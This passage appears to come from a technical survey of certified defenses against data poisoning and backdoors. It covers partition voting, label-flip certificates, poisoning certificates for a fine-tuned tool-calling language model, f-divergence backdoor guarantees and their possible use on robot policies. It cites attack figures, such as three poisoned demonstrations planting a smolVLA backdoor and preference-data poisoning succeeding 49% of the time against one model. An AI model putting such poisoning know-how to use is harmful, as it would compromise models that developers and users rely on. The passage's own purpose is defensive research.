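Learners that need less data get around this trade-off. Wang and colleagues reduced the data needed for image models by training on more varied altered copies of each picture. Their models matched the earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on traffic signs. This let them split the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the certified number of changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs.

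The conjecture doesn't cover sequential decisions, but the same trade-off looks severe for robots. If a developer has 200 demonstrations and a usable policy needs 50, the data can be split into only four parts, and even a unanimous vote tolerates at most two changes. Three poisoned demonstrations were enough to plant the smolVLA backdoor.

### New certificates from outside reinforcement learning

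Three papers from 2026 relax different assumptions behind these methods.

The label certificate of Mohgaonkar and colleagues requires counting how many false labels each model can withstand. For a strongly regularized, infinitely wide network with two classes, the prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights don't depend on those labels. Suppose five examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 9. Reversing the label behind one of the 3s lowers the total to 3, and then reversing the label behind the other lowers it to −3, so the smallest successful attack changes two labels.

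Splitting the data into more parts can weaken this method's certificate, and it did so much more on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. The median certificate for the digits covered 356 false labels with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These results don't refute the conjecture, which assumes a stronger attacker who can add and delete whole examples.

In behavior cloning with a fixed list of actions, the recorded action serves as the label, so the method might extend to cloned policies when the attacker changes only actions. Someone would first have to adapt it to networks of practical size and to errors that build up over an episode. It wouldn't cover clean-label attacks, which change only the observations.

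*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to generated text. It distinguishes *stability*, meaning that no word of an answer changes, from *validity*, meaning that an attacker can't force a particular harmful answer. In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool calls into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call.

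The 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running them one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Ghitu and Wicker leave triggered backdoors as an open problem.

Voting also helped in a test that no certificate covered. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against a vote among 20 models.

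Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, include the trigger in the guarantee. It holds within set limits on the number of altered training images, the size of each alteration and the size of the trigger at test time. They train 1,000 to 10,000 models on small random samples of the data, add noise to the training and test images, and take a vote of the models' predictions. If each model is trained on 100 images and 2% of the dataset is poisoned, about two of those images will be poisoned, and the noise can help to mask them.

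On the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, more than 45% of test images were correctly classified with a certificate when 2% of the training set was poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling certified almost no images when more than 0.5% was poisoned.

Rose and Oprea kept the trigger in that test faint by limiting its size to 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a 4 × 4 square from black to white is a change of size 4, so BAFFLE's white square could far exceed the limit. A policy would also need a guarantee for the trigger's whole duration, and changes of size 1 in each of twenty frames have a combined size of about 4.5.

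### Robot policies

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their certificates on a VLA or a behavior-cloned robot policy, and the three 2026 papers don't include such a test either.

The privacy bound would be the easiest to transfer, because it applies to any learner trained with the required noise. If a successful attempt counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then b = 1. If clean policies succeed 90% of the time, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed success rate is about 55%, or 49% after allowing for sampling error. A developer would have to train 50 policies and run 500 trials on the robot to establish this guarantee. With only 200 demonstrations, each one also has a large influence on every update, so the noise needed to hide that influence would probably hurt performance much more than it did on HalfCheetah.

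Ghitu and Wicker's method could suit models such as OpenVLA, which predict each part of a movement as a word-like token, but votes for neighboring positions would still count as disagreement. A changed token also changes what the camera records next, so a developer would need a certificate for the robot's physical movement as well as for the tokens.
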